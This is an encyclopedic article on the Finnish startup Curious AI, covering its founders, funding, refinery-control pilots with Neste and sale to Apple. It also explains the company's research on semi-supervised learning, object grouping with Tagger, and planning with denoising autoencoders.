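# Curious AI: Harri Valpola's company, its research on machines that plan, and its sale to Apple

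## Curious AI from its founding in 2015 to its sale to Apple

Curious AI, formally The Curious AI Company, was an artificial intelligence startup in Helsinki. The Finnish computer scientist Harri Valpola founded it in 2015 with four colleagues and ran it as chief executive. Apple bought it, most likely in 2021 or shortly before. The company raised a few million euros of venture capital. Its researchers published work on networks that learn from very few labelled examples, separate a scene into objects, and plan ahead, while its engineers tried to build products for reading documents and running industrial plants. Valpola's larger aim was to build a machine that could predict the results of its actions before taking them, and so work with a human expert as a colleague.

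### Valpola's research and ZenRobotics

Valpola trained in Helsinki, which has a long history of research on neural networks. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, and it learns by adjusting the strength of the connections. According to Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Harri Valpola*, a third-party biography, he ran simulations in 1994 and 1995 for Teuvo Kohonen, the Finnish pioneer whose self-organising maps group similar data without being given correct answers. His 2000 doctoral thesis addressed the related problem of finding the hidden causes behind a set of measurements. After postdoctoral research in Zurich in 2003, he was a research fellow from 2004 to 2010 at Helsinki University of Technology, which became part of Aalto University in 2010.

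In 2007 Valpola co-founded ZenRobotics to give robots a brain-inspired AI that could cope with unstructured surroundings. The company ended up with a much narrower product, robots that sort waste. According to a timeline in ThisisFINLAND's *Finland is making the most of artificial intelligence*, a ZenRobotics robot that had learned to sort objects on its own began picking useful material out of industrial waste in 2012. The Lifeboat Foundation biography puts the difficulty of the data first among the problems that held ZenRobotics back. Waste on a conveyor belt arrives broken, dirty and piled up, and a robot can gather experience only as fast as its arm can move. Valpola's answer, which he took to his next company, was to "get the computer to do it for you" by having the network itself clean up dirty data.

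In *Research of Harri Valpola*, Valpola attributes a gap in his publications to those years of applied work. By 2014 the sorting robot was more or less ready and he went back to research. Tapani Raiko, a co-founder of Curious AI, dates its founding to September 2015 on his university web page, *Tapani Raiko*. He led a deep learning group at Aalto and had been a senior scientist at ZenRobotics. *Companies*, the portfolio list of early investor Lifeline Ventures, names the other three co-founders as Antti Rasmus, Timo Haanpää and Mathias Berglund. Valpola describes both of his companies as ways of commercialising what his research groups at Aalto had found.

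### "A computer that can imagine"

Valpola liked to explain the company by dividing the history of AI into three waves, as he did for ThisisFINLAND in 2018. In the first wave, from the 1960s, programmers wrote the rules by hand. His example was route planning. The second wave uses supervised learning, in which people supply examples labelled with the correct answer, such as a photograph with the word "dog" attached, and the network adjusts itself until it gives those answers too. This wave included speech recognition, image recognition and machine translation. The third wave was to be "autonomous artificial intelligence". Valpola thought in 2018 that no product yet used it, although research laboratories had had working prototypes for some time.

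Labels are expensive because a person has to write each one. Children need far fewer. In *Curious Finnish startup researches third wave of AI*, Koskenlaakso (2018) reports Valpola's comparison with a child whose mother points out a dog a couple of times and perhaps corrects a mistake about a sheep. The child learns the rest by looking around. Semi-supervised learning similarly trains a machine on many unlabelled examples and a few that carry the correct answer, while unsupervised learning uses no labels. Curious AI became known in this field for its 2015 ladder network, which learned to read handwritten digits from a handful of labelled examples. The company then developed Tagger, which identified on its own which parts of an input belong to the same object.

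In 2017 Valpola called the AI then in use "a stupid lizard brain" that needed so much data because it understood nothing of the world's complexity. He said he wanted to build something "more like the mammalian brain". On this view, learning from few examples was a sign that a system understood how things are related, and such a system might also be able to reason about things it had never encountered.

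The reasoning part was called System 2, a term from psychology. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, Daniel Kahneman uses it for thought that is slow, deliberate and conscious, while System 1 is fast, automatic and unconscious. A network that recognises a face in a single pass is doing something like System 1. An account of Valpola's ideas from SHIFT, a Finnish business festival that covered the future of intelligence in 2018, describes AlphaGo as a partial exception. AlphaGo, the program from Google's DeepMind that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, combined an intuition trained on many games with something close to System 2, in that it could follow possible moves forward and predict the winner. It could do this because programmers had given it the rules of Go. Nobody can write down the rules of a refinery or an accounts department in the same way, so Curious AI proposed that the machine learn them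 from data and then use them to plan.

Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI concerned with learning to act. In model-free reinforcement learning, a system learns only by trial and error, trying actions and repeating those that are rewarded. Model-based reinforcement learning adds a forward model, a network that predicts the next state of the world from the current state and an action. The system can then predict an action's result before taking it, and reject the action if the predicted result is bad. This matters in a chemical plant, where no owner will let a program open valves at random to see what happens.

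This is roughly what Valpola meant when he said, "We are looking for a computer that can imagine." The quote appears in Science|Business' *Imagining the future of artificial intelligence* (2018). Business Finland, a state agency that supported the company and had no reason to criticize it, supplied the text. The planned product was a digital coworker, a system that plans and works alongside a human expert. Valpola imagined the two asking each other questions such as "What do you mean?" or "what would happen if we did this?" According to SHIFT, the person still makes the final decision, and makes a better one by knowing the likely effects of each action. Valpola expected digital coworkers, which need only a simpler form of autonomous AI, to arrive much sooner than machines more intelligent than people.

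### The investors

Balderton Capital's *Investment Update* of 5 October 2015 announced Curious AI's first seed funding, €800,000 from Balderton, Lifeline Ventures and the investment firm Invus. Balderton explained its investment by saying that most AI at the time needed people to train, guide and adjust it, while Valpola's team was working on machines that learn statistical patterns with less of that help.

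The same three came back two years later, with company. The announcement, Balderton Capital's *The Curious AI Company raises $3.675m to continue pioneering AI research*, names Court Westcott as leader of the round. Westcott, an investor with a focus on AI, put in money through his firm Cosmist Capital and joined the board as chairman. The other new investors were

- Data Collective, an American venture firm that now goes by DCVC;
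- Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian programmer who helped to build Skype and has since given money to research on the dangers of advanced AI;
- Tekes, the Finnish Funding Agency for Innovation, whose work passed to Business Finland in 2018.

Balderton's announcement doesn't explain why Tallinn invested. It says some of the company's research was still "under wraps", so the investors were paying for more than the published papers. Science|Business dates the round to September 2017.

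The total the company raised is less certain. The two announced rounds come to a little under €4 million at the exchange rate of the time. A Spanish government startup database, startups.one.gob.es' *The Curious AI Сompany*, gives €5.3 million, including a €1.2 million convertible loan that neither of Balderton's announcements mentions. Tech.eu's *The curious AI company* gives €800,000, which evidently leaves out everything after the seed round. The higher total is plausible, since startups often take a convertible loan between rounds, but a database entry is weak evidence for it. By any of these figures, Curious AI was a small company with a very ambitious goal, and it needed customers fairly soon.

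### Pilot projects and the work with Neste

Valpola also went to customers early because of how he thought general AI would develop. He told Science|Business that it would emerge from "a long succession of increasingly complex systems", each solving somebody's real problem, rather than from a research laboratory. By May 2018, after two years of work on the core technology, the company had two pilots under way.

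One pilot was software to understand the contents of documents. According to SHIFT, it was for reading paper documents so that people would spend less time typing in data. It is the less well recorded of the pilots, and no customer's name or measurement of its accuracy has been found.

The other pilot was to help an operator run an industrial process, such as a chemical plant with hundreds of components and thousands of measurements a day. The system would monitor the plant, learn how it behaves and advise the operator on how to run it better. Useful data were scarce here too, even though a plant may have decades of records. Valpola pointed out that twenty years of records would not be enough, because so much would have changed in that time and would go on changing. A system that needs huge amounts of past data to learn is therefore at a disadvantage even where those data exist. This was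 probably the company's best commercial argument for its kind of research.

In June 2018 Neste, a Finnish oil refiner and renewable diesel producer, announced that its engineering arm, Neste Engineering Solutions, would work with Curious AI on NAPCON, a family of software products that help to run and optimise process plants (Neste, 2018). Curious AI's head of sales, Kalle Raita, spoke of starting to ship a prediction and control product.

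In November 2019, Neste (2019) announced pilot testing of NAPCON Advisor, a digital assistant for plant operators. Curious AI supplied the machine learning that predicts the process and generates the best sequence of actions, and NAPCON supplied the knowledge of refineries. The partners had tested the system on NAPCON's plant simulator and on data from a real plant. Neste reported that the system predicted complex, non-linear processes accurately and suggested safe, efficient actions. It also reported that during a mode change, when a plant moves from one way of running to another, profit was higher under the AI's suggested actions than with an experienced operator working unaided.

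This is the closest thing to a measured result in Curious AI's commercial history, but the evidence is limited. Neste's announcement didn't give the size of the extra profit or the number of operators or trials, and referred readers to a white paper for more. The technology was only then entering pilot testing, so the comparison presumably took place on the simulator and not in a running plant. The system was also compared with unaided human operators, who are easier to beat than advanced process control, the established software for this job. NAPCON already sold that software, and a plant manager deciding whether to buy the new system would want to know how the two compared. Still, planning with a learned model can go badly wrong when the model is inaccurate, and a refinery engineering firm satisfied enough to move to a pilot had presumably seen it work a fair number of times. Valpola concluded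 that machine learning can handle real-world processes, and he called the approach "system 2 AI".

Neste expected to sell the product in 2020. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *NAPCON launches ML-based crude column on-line yield optimisation solution* reported its launch in May 2021 for the crude column, the tower in which a refinery separates crude oil into its fractions. Rais's *New Innovation Machine-Learning Solution for Crude Column On-Line Yield Optimization* describes a program that predicts the column's behaviour in real time, works through possible scenarios and proposes actions, while the operator stays in charge. Depending on the case, the aim can be to make more of the most valuable products, emit less carbon dioxide or reduce the use of utilities. The program can predict up to six hours ahead, according to a trade article in Hydrocarbon Engineering (2022). This matches what Curious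 AI had set out to make, including leaving decisions to a human. But Rais credits the product to Neste Engineering Solutions and does not mention Curious AI, and it is unclear how much of the startup's software was still in the product by then.

Valpola also talked about modelling paper mills and sewage filters in a May 2020 interview. The interview notes, Machine Learning Street Talk's *Harri Valpola* (2020), describe these as hard modelling problems and link to an article on the company's website about deep learning in the pulp, paper and packaging industry. The notes don't name any mill or waterworks as a customer or give any results.

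### The sale to Apple

The venture firm DCVC invested in Curious AI in 2017. Its web page *Curious AI* lists the investment as an exit by acquisition, with Apple as the buyer. DCVC gives neither a date nor a price for the sale.

The date of the sale has to be inferred from other evidence. Lifeline Ventures lists Curious AI as "Exited" under 2021 but doesn't name a buyer. Valpola was still chief executive when Machine Learning Street Talk published its interview on 25 May 2020, which rules out a much earlier sale. FOV Ventures, an investor in his next company, writes that the team worked at Apple for three years after selling Curious AI, and Valpola says the next company was founded in 2023. A sale around the start of 2021 would fit all of this. A sale in late 2021 would leave too little time for three years at Apple, unless the founders set up the new company before they left.

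Apple's reasons for buying Curious AI are also unclear. DCVC says the company worked on real-time computer vision for robots and other problems of autonomy. Lifeline describes office automation tools that save money over existing IT systems, with human-level knowledge work as the eventual goal. Each description fits part of Curious AI's work, but neither investor links that part to Apple's plans. There is better evidence that Valpola himself went to Apple, since Aalto University's *Podcast about artificial intelligence* lists an episode in which he discusses his career at Apple. Raiko also left Aalto for Apple, but his page does not connect the move with the sale.

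### System 2 AI

Valpola is now chief scientist of System 2 AI Ltd, named after the phrase he had used for the Neste work. FOV Ventures names the team as Valpola, Mathias Berglund and Alexander Ilin, and says that it led a recent funding round with strong backing from Westcott Investment Group. The Westcott name also appears in Neste's 2018 list of Curious AI's backers. The biographies on System 2 AI's website suggest that Valpola and Berglund had been at Apple, while Ilin, a former Aalto professor who had worked at Curious AI, had been at Amazon, although FOV writes as if all three had been at Apple.

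Valpola's new company, System 2 AI, has similar goals to Curious AI's. It wants AI that forms a coherent picture of the world, including cause and effect, and uses it to simulate and plan. Its investor again promises "digital co-workers". Curious AI trained its own networks, whereas System 2 AI builds on Llama-3, a large language model that Meta released for others to use and modify. Llama-3 already has broad knowledge, and the new company sees the ability to learn on the job as the missing piece.

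A language model normally stops learning once its training ends. To teach it a firm's procedures, a user has to put them in the prompt, the text the model receives with each request, and the prompt grows with every new lesson. FOV compares this to a person with amnesia who relies on a growing set of sticky notes. System 2 AI's method is a form of context distillation, which trains a model to behave without instructions in the prompt as it would with them. In each cycle, the system collects experience on a task, a person corrects it with hints, and further training writes the lesson into the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

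FOV reports that the resulting system outperformed GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 on complex tasks that require several steps of looking up information, using software tools and reasoning. FOV gives no scores and does not name the tasks, and newer models have long since surpassed both GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3. If the system had already received hints on tasks of the same kind, as it is supposed to under this method, it also had an advantage over general models that had received none. A fairer test would include the same hints in the other models' prompts and check whether the system trained on them still performed better.

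## Learning from few labels and separating objects: the ladder network and Tagger

Curious AI's ladder network and Tagger both grew out of denoising, which means training a network to recover clean data from a noisy copy. Denoising needs no labels, because the clean original is the correct answer.

A small example shows what a network learns this way. Suppose the temperature in a room is usually about 10 degrees, with a variance of 4, and a thermometer whose random error has a variance of 1 reads 14. For a case like this, where both the temperature and the error follow a bell curve, *Semi-Supervised Learning with Ladder Networks* (Rasmus, Valpola and colleagues, 2015) gives the best estimate as a weighted average of the reading and the usual value. The weight on the reading is the variance of the true temperature divided by the sum of the two variances, or 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8, so the estimate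 is 0.8 × 14 + 0.2 × 10 = 13.2 degrees. If the thermometer's error also had a variance of 4, the weight would drop to 0.5 and the estimate to 12.

The calculation requires knowing which temperatures are usual. Similarly, a network that removes noise from images has to learn what images usually look like, such as which strokes go together in a handwritten 7. A network trained only to remove noise is a denoising autoencoder (DAE). Curious AI later used one to keep a planner's plans realistic.

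### The ladder network

A plain DAE is hard to combine with a classifier because it has to keep every detail of an image in order to rebuild it, while a classifier should ignore most details, such as how thick the pen was. The ladder network addresses this by denoising at every layer. It processes each training image twice, once clean and once with noise added to the image and to every layer above it. The network's decoder then works down from the top layer to the image, estimating each layer's clean values from that layer's noisy values and its own estimate for the layer above. Because the decoder can get the details from the lower layers, the upper layers don't have to keep them.

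Training minimises the sum of two losses. The classification loss is high when the noisy pass gives the correct label a low probability. The denoising loss adds up the squared differences between the clean values and the decoder's estimates at every layer, with a separate weight for each layer. Labelled images contribute to both losses, and unlabelled images only to the denoising loss.

Rasmus and his colleagues tested this on MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. With 100 labelled images and the rest of the 60,000 training images unlabelled, the ladder network misread 1.06% of the test digits. A similar network that learned from the 100 labelled images alone misread 21.74%, and the best earlier method in their comparison misread 2.12%. When every training image had a label, the gap between the ladder network and the similar network was much smaller (0.57% against 0.80%).

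These figures make the method look a little better than it is. The team used 10,000 more labelled images to choose the network's settings, which was customary, but they acknowledge that nobody with only 100 labels could do this. Denoising at every layer also mattered less than the argument for it suggests, since a version with a denoising cost on the image alone reached an error of 1.09%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, a simplified ladder network with 4,000 labels reduced the error only from 23.33% to 20.40%.

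The company's next method for learning from few labels was Mean Teacher, which has no decoder. Tarvainen and Valpola (2017), in *Mean teachers are better role models*, train a "student" network to match the output of a "teacher" network for the same image under different noise. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. On photographs of house numbers, 250 of them labeled, the method had an error rate of 4.35%, compared with 27.77% for training on the labeled photographs alone.

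### Which features belong together

All of these tests use one label per image. An image with several objects raises another difficulty, which neuroscientists call the binding problem. An ordinary network may detect red, blue, a square and a circle, but that list is the same whether the image shows a red square beside a blue circle or a blue square beside a red circle. Modern image generators still have this problem. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (Li, Salehi and colleagues, 2025) mentions pictures in which a dog and a cat both end up wearing sunglasses and a sun-hat.

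A solution requires perceptual grouping, or deciding which parts of an input belong to the same object. Aalto University's *Artificial intelligence brings efficiency to processing pictures and sound* quotes Antti Rasmus's example of a household robot that has to pick up a mat sticking out from under a sofa on two sides. The robot must work out that the two visible pieces are one mat.

Valpola thought grouping was central to better AI. In *Tagger*, he and his co-authors call it "crucial to human perception" and expect it to help neural networks with harder tasks (Greff, Rasmus and colleagues, 2016). They point out that no single grouping is correct. A driver can treat a row of buildings as one thing, but a visitor looking for a particular house cannot. The researchers therefore let the network find whichever groupings helped with denoising, instead of giving it correct ones to copy.

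### How Tagger works

Tagger receives a noisy image and tries to recover the clean one by dividing it among a fixed number of groups, four in the main experiments. Each group holds two numbers for every pixel:

- its reconstruction, which is the value it predicts for the pixel if the pixel belongs to that group;
- its share, which is the probability that the pixel does belong to it.

Each pixel's shares add up to one across the groups. Tagger predicts the pixel by averaging the groups' reconstructions of it, weighted by each group's share.

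Every group starts with the same reconstruction, the average value in the data, and with random shares. A single ladder network, with its own noise and denoising losses switched off, then refines every group at every step. It takes in the group's current reconstruction and shares, along with two signals calculated from the noisy image. One indicates whether raising or lowering each reconstructed pixel would fit the noisy image better, and the other compares how well the groups predict each noisy pixel. The network returns a new reconstruction and new shares, and the cycle repeats, three times in training and five in testing.

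The training loss is the negative log probability that Tagger assigns to the clean image, summed over the steps. It contains nothing about objects. *Neural Expectation Maximization* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2017), a follow-up to Tagger, explains that groups can still come to match objects because some of an object's pixels help predict the rest of it but help little in predicting the pixels of other objects.

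A row of three white pixels is enough to work through one step by hand. The first two belong to an object on the left and the third to an object on the right. Noise flips each pixel between black and white with a probability of 0.2, as in Tagger's experiments with black-and-white images. Here it has turned the middle pixel black. Two groups, A and B, each still have a share of 0.5 in every pixel, but A has begun to reconstruct the left object and B the right one.

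| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | white | white | white |
| Noisy image | white | black | white |
| A's reconstruction (probability of white) | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| B's reconstruction (probability of white) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Probability of the noisy value under A | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Probability of the noisy value under B | 0.26 | 0.68 | 0.74 |

The last two rows are calculated from the others. Under A, the first pixel looks white in the noisy image if it is white and the noise leaves it unchanged (0.9 × 0.8) or if it is black and the noise flips it (0.1 × 0.2), so the total probability is 0.74. Tagger divides each of these probabilities by their sum over the groups, which is already one in this example.

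Judged separately, the first pixel would go to A and the other two to B. This would be wrong for the middle pixel, because noise has changed its value. But the network processes all of a group's pixels together, and if solid objects were common in its training, it could have learned that a gap in the middle of one is probably noise. Its exact output depends on too many weights to work out by hand, so this example assumes that it gives A shares of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 and reconstructions of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.1. B gets the remaining shares of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, and reconstructions of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.95.

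The overall probability that the middle pixel is white then rises from 0.5 to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76. For each outer pixel it rises from 0.5 to 0.865. The loss on the three pixels falls from 2.08 to 0.56. Training adjusts the weights to make such improvements more likely.

### Results on shapes and textured digits

The first experiment used 60,000 unlabeled black-and-white training images of 20 × 20 pixels, each with three triangles or squares at random positions. Greff and his colleagues scored the groupings by adjusted mutual information, which is about 0 for a random grouping and 1 for a perfect one. They ignored the background and the places where shapes overlapped. Tagger scored 0.79, or 0.97 with a different method of rescaling the values inside the network. An earlier grouping method scored 0.61. Tagger put two identical shapes into separate groups, so it wasn't just sorting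 pixels by type of shape.

The second experiment was harder. The team filled handwritten digits with wavy textures and placed them on a textured background, with either one digit or two heavily overlapping digits in each image. They first trained Tagger without labels, then trained it to classify the digits. The table gives the error rates on test images. Guessing would give an error rate of 90% for one digit and 80% for two.

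| Network | One digit, 50,000 labels | One digit, 1,000 labels | Two digits, 50,000 labels | Two digits, 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fully connected network | 31.1 | 89.0 | 55.2 | 79.4 |
| Ladder network | 7.2 | 30.5 | 41.1 | 68.5 |
| Convolutional network | 3.9 | 52.4 | 12.6 | 79.1 |
| Tagger | 4.0 | 10.5 | 7.9 | 24.9 |

A convolutional network looks for the same small patterns all over an image, which gives it a built-in advantage with pictures. Tagger has no such advantage and would do equally well if someone scrambled the pixels of every image in the same way. It still matched the convolutional network on images of one digit and beat it on images of two. With two digits and 1,000 labels, Tagger made far fewer errors than the ladder network did with 50,000.

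IBTimes UK reported in 2016 that Tagger was right 75.1% of the time and a traditional network only 21%. Those figures match the comparison with a convolutional network on two digits with 1,000 labels, but that network learned from only the 1,000 labelled images, while Tagger had another 49,000 without labels. The ladder network is a fairer comparison because it had exactly the same images and labels as Tagger. It was right 31.5% of the time, still far below Tagger.

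Some of the remaining gap may come from how the networks gave their answers. Tagger could name a digit for each group, whereas the other networks had to split a single answer between two digits. One NIPS reviewer of *Tagger* (2016) wanted those networks to have a separate output for each digit. This probably doesn't explain most of the difference, since the convolutional network reached 12.6% with a single answer when it had enough labels.

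The team also tried the task on five people. After days of practice, the best of them had an error rate of about 10% on one digit and 30% on two, and needed over half a minute for each two-digit image. The test was informal, and it is better evidence of how strange the images are than of whether Tagger can see as well as a person.

The reviewers complained most often that the paper described its method unclearly, but some also objected to the artificial images. One wrote that the examples "were specifically constructed as a perfect match for this network", and two asked for tests on real photographs, which the paper doesn't include. IBTimes UK reported that the company was already talking to car manufacturers about self-driving cars, but the paper's tests used much simpler images, such as 28 × 28 pixel digits. Aalto University's announcement describes a robot learning to group what it sees,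 but the experiments involved no robot. Tagger worked on still images and didn't choose or plan actions.

Tagger also needed someone to set the number of groups. This was a fairly mild restriction, because spare groups stayed empty and the number could be changed after training. A more basic limit was that all the groups were on one level, so Tagger could not represent a wheel as both an object and part of a car.

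### Tagger's successors

Curious AI extended the ladder network and Tagger to video in *Recurrent Ladder Networks* (Prémont-Schwarz, Ilin and colleagues, 2017), which added a memory that carries information from one step to the next at every layer. The new version of Tagger, RTagger, can learn by predicting the next frame and so use movement to tell objects apart. It scored 0.75 for grouping on videos of two moving digits. Predicting the next frame is close to what a forward model does, though RTagger's prediction doesn't depend on an action.

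In the same paper, with 30,000 labels, RTagger had an error rate of 5.9% on new textured digits and Tagger had 12.15%, but Tagger's figure covers only the two of its five training runs that succeeded. With 1,000 labels, the company's researchers couldn't get Tagger to train at all.

Neural expectation maximization, developed by two of Tagger's authors and Sjoerd van Steenkiste, uses a formula to calculate each group's share of a pixel, instead of having a network learn it. Its better version scored 0.826 on simple shapes with about a twentieth of Tagger's parameters, slightly above Tagger's 0.79 but well below Tagger's best score of 0.97. The comparison is rough because the images were a different size. In *Spatial Mixture Models with Learnable Deep Priors for Perceptual Grouping*, Yuan, Li and Xue (2019) found two weaknesses in this family of methods. The methods mix up an object's shape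 with its appearance, and they either leave out the background or treat it as one more object, although its outline is much more complicated than an object's.

Slot attention, which Locatello and colleagues introduced in 2020, became the standard approach. A slot is a short list of numbers that describes one object. As *Improving Object-centric Learning with Query Optimization* (2022) explains, the slots compete for the features of an image, and the network refines them over several rounds. Like Tagger, slot attention relies on competition and repeated refinement, with the number of slots set in advance. Researchers were still trying to let that number vary in *MetaSlot* (2025) and *QASA* (2026).

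Slot methods now work on real photographs, helped by reconstructing the features found by a large pretrained network instead of raw pixels. *Slot-RAE* (2026) reports a score of 49.0 out of 100 on PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, the highest among the unsupervised methods it compares. The score measures how much the discovered objects overlap with the real ones.

Programs that learn from images with the objects already outlined separate objects much better than programs that learn without outlines. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, tested both kinds on artificial scenes of 11 to 23 realistic objects. The best slot method scored 29.9 for how well its outlines fitted the objects, and Segment Anything, a program trained on 11 million images, scored 69.7. They conclude that separating objects is largely solved for anyone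 willing to use such programs. They also found a lack of evidence that separating objects helps a network learn from fewer examples. Tagger's results with 1,000 labels are some evidence that it does, though only on artificial images.

It is less clear that a network needs a special mechanism for grouping. In the Tagger paper, Greff and colleagues accepted that other networks could in principle learn to group, but doubted that they would easily discover how. Li and colleagues tested large vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and have no slots or groups. Using the internal values of the best one, a simple classifier was 90.2% accurate at identifying whether two patches belonged to the same object, compared with 72.6% for always answering "different". Accuracy was lowest, at 76.3%, for a network trained to fill in hidden patches, the training task closest to Tagger's denoising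 of those tested.

Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, found that the signal fades as the distance between two patches grows, so it is weaker on large objects. It is also less reliable at separating two objects of the same kind. Tagger could do this, at least with triangles and squares.

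## Planning with a learned model: the 2019 denoising autoencoder paper

Tagger separated the objects in still images, but a digital coworker also has to choose actions. When a machine plans with a model it has learned, the search tends to pick plans that work only in the model. *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders* (Boney, Di Palo and colleagues, 2019) addressed this problem with a denoising autoencoder (DAE), a network that learns what familiar data look like by removing noise from them. Valpola was one of the paper's seven authors.

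### Planning with a forward model

A forward model predicts one step at a time. To predict a whole plan's outcome, a program feeds each prediction back into the model. The model predicts the second state from the first state and the first action, the third from the predicted second state and the second action, and so on to the end of the plan. A reward function scores each step, for example by how close a factory's output is to its target, and the sum of the scores is the plan's predicted return. Trajectory optimization is the search for the actions with the highest predicted return. Boney and his colleagues assumed that the reward function was known, so the machine had to learn only how the world responds.

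The researchers used two search methods. The cross-entropy method draws many random plans, keeps those that score best, draws new plans similar to them, and repeats. Adam, a method also used to train neural networks, calculates how a small change in each action would alter the predicted return and adjusts all the actions accordingly. Adam is usually more powerful when a plan contains many numbers.

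Small errors add up over a long plan. If a model predicts that a cart moves 1.05 metres per step when it really moves 1 metre, the prediction is a metre off after 20 steps. Most planners therefore carry out only the first action, observe the result and plan again. Each new plan starts from the cart's true position, so the prediction for the step the cart takes is only 5 centimetres off.

Replanning helps less with errors that the search picks out. Suppose that 1,000 plans would all really return 100, and that the model's predictions for them have random errors with a standard deviation of 10. The plan with the highest prediction will, on average, appear to return about 132, and the extra 32 points are all error. With only ten plans, it would appear to return about 115. A more thorough search thus widens the gap between the predicted and actual return. This is model exploitation, and Boney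 and colleagues compare it to an adversarial attack, in which someone alters an image until a classifier gives the wrong answer. They add that replanning can make the problem worse, because each search usually starts from the previous plan and optimizes it further.

### A penalty for unfamiliar plans

A forward model is most reliable on situations like those in its training data. Boney and his colleagues trained a DAE on the same past experience as the forward model, then had it denoise each candidate plan in short, overlapping windows of observations and actions. If a window looks familiar, the DAE changes it little. If it looks strange, the DAE changes it a lot. The squared size of the change is the penalty, and the planner maximizes

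score = predicted return − α × penalty,

where α sets how much familiarity matters. Say plan A has a predicted return of 120 and a penalty of 30, while plan B has a return of 100 and a penalty of 2. With α at 1, B wins by 98 to 90. With α at 0.5, A wins by 105 to 99. The right setting depends on how far the forward model can be trusted outside its data, and the team found α to be one of the settings that mattered most.

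The size of the DAE's change is meaningful because of a result from the theory of denoising. For noise that follows a bell curve with variance σ², the best possible denoiser is

g(x) = x + σ² ∇ log p(x).

Here p(x) is the density of the noisy data, which measures how common values near x are. The gradient of its logarithm, ∇ log p(x), points towards more common values, so the denoiser moves each point in that direction.

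This is easy to check with data from a standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and variance 1. Adding noise with a variance of 0.25 raises the variance to 1.25, so the gradient at x is −x / 1.25. At x = 2, the denoiser returns 2 − 0.25 × 2 / 1.25 = 1.6. The weighted average from the thermometer example gives the same answer, since the weight on the reading is 1 / 1.25 = 0.8. The denoiser has moved the point by 0.4, so the penalty is 0.4² = 0.16. At x = 4, twice as far from the centre, the penalty is four times as large.

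### The simulated reactor

The first test was close to the company's industrial pilots. It used a simulated chemical reactor in which substances A and C combine to form a liquid product, D. A controller can adjust three valves and read ten measurements. The task was to raise production from 100 to 130 kmol/h as fast as possible while keeping the pressure under 3000 kPa. (The paper's main text gives the limit as 300 kPa, evidently a slip, since the target pressure was 2850.)

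The team collected about 0.5 million steps of data while conventional PI controllers ran the reactor towards randomly chosen targets. A PI controller adjusts a valve according to the current and accumulated error. The planner then optimized 30 hours of valve settings, or 300 steps, and the simulator ran the whole plan without replanning.

Without the penalty, the plan changed the valves abruptly, the reactor stopped matching the predictions, and the pressure exceeded its limit. The search had started from a workable plan, the PI controllers' valve settings, and 10,000 rounds of optimization had made it worse. With the penalty, the reactor followed the predictions closely and reached its targets in about ten hours, much faster than it did under the PI controllers.

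This is a striking result for a plan that ran without feedback, but it covers only one task on one simulator. If the steps in the data were as long as those in the plan, the model had also learned from nearly six years of operation. Few real plants stay the same for that long, as Valpola liked to point out. The reactor comes from a 1993 paper by N. Lawrence Ricker on model predictive control, the established method for planning and replanning. However, Boney and his colleagues compared their plan only with PI controllers, which are simpler.

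### Half-cheetah and the other motor tasks

The other tests used five simulated bodies, from a pole balanced on a cart to a four-legged "ant". The most informative test used Half-cheetah, a two-legged runner with six joints that earns reward for speed. The team took three forward models already trained for 300 episodes with PETS, a leading method that combines the predictions of several networks, and ran each model for five episodes with each planning method. The table gives the average returns.

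| Search method | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy method | 10,955 ± 2,865 | 12,967 ± 3,216 |
| Adam | failed | 12,796 ± 2,716 |

Adam's failure is the clearest evidence for the paper's argument. This stronger search method drove the simulator into unstable states, and the penalty made Adam usable. The 18% improvement under the cross-entropy method is less certain. If the ± figures are standard deviations over the 15 episodes, the difference is about 1.8 standard errors. The result also comes from only three models, and another three might have given a noticeably different figure.

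On the cart and pole, the penalty made little difference because the planner wasn't exploiting the model even without it. The paper attributes this to the small number of controls. The length of the plan probably matters too. A cart-and-pole plan has 25 numbers to adjust and a Half-cheetah plan has 180. The reactor has only three valves, but its plan has 900 numbers.

The team also trained everything from scratch, with a single network as the forward model. Half-cheetah learned to run well within a couple of episodes, faster than with PETS. This was partly because the team trained the forward model for longer, making at least 100 passes over the data after each episode, where PETS used five. With that change, a single network did almost as well as PETS even without the penalty, and adding the penalty improved the results further.

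After about ten episodes, however, progress stopped well short of what PETS eventually reached. A better way of running is unfamiliar at first, so the penalty discourages the planner from trying it. Adding random noise to the actions raised the later returns considerably. But one reviewer pointed out in NeurIPS's reviews of *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders* (2019) that the method still didn't beat PETS after 50 episodes.

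The same reviewer objected to the paper's suggestion that the method suits tasks where safe exploration is important. The penalty measures whether the forward model is likely to be right, and the experiments never tested whether a plan might break something. Each round of planning can also go slightly beyond the last, and the new data make that region familiar, so a series of small steps could still end somewhere dangerous.

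### Whether a planner can exploit the DAE

A DAE is also a neural network and makes mistakes, so a planner might find an unfamiliar plan that the DAE happens to leave unchanged. Boney and his colleagues acknowledge this danger for other networks, but they write that "planning will not exploit" the DAE's inaccuracies, because a DAE models the gradient of the log density directly.

The reasoning is that an ordinary density model scores how familiar a plan is, and a search that follows the slope of that score will move toward plans it wrongly scores as familiar. A denoising autoencoder instead outputs a direction in which to change the plan. That direction may be wrong in places, but there is no reason for the errors to consistently steer the search toward the plans where they are largest.

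This argument applies only if the planner uses the DAE's output as a direction and ignores how that output would change with the plan. The team found no benefit in doing this, so in the experiments they subtracted the squared change instead. Adam can use the gradient of that penalty, and the cross-entropy method doesn't use gradients at all.

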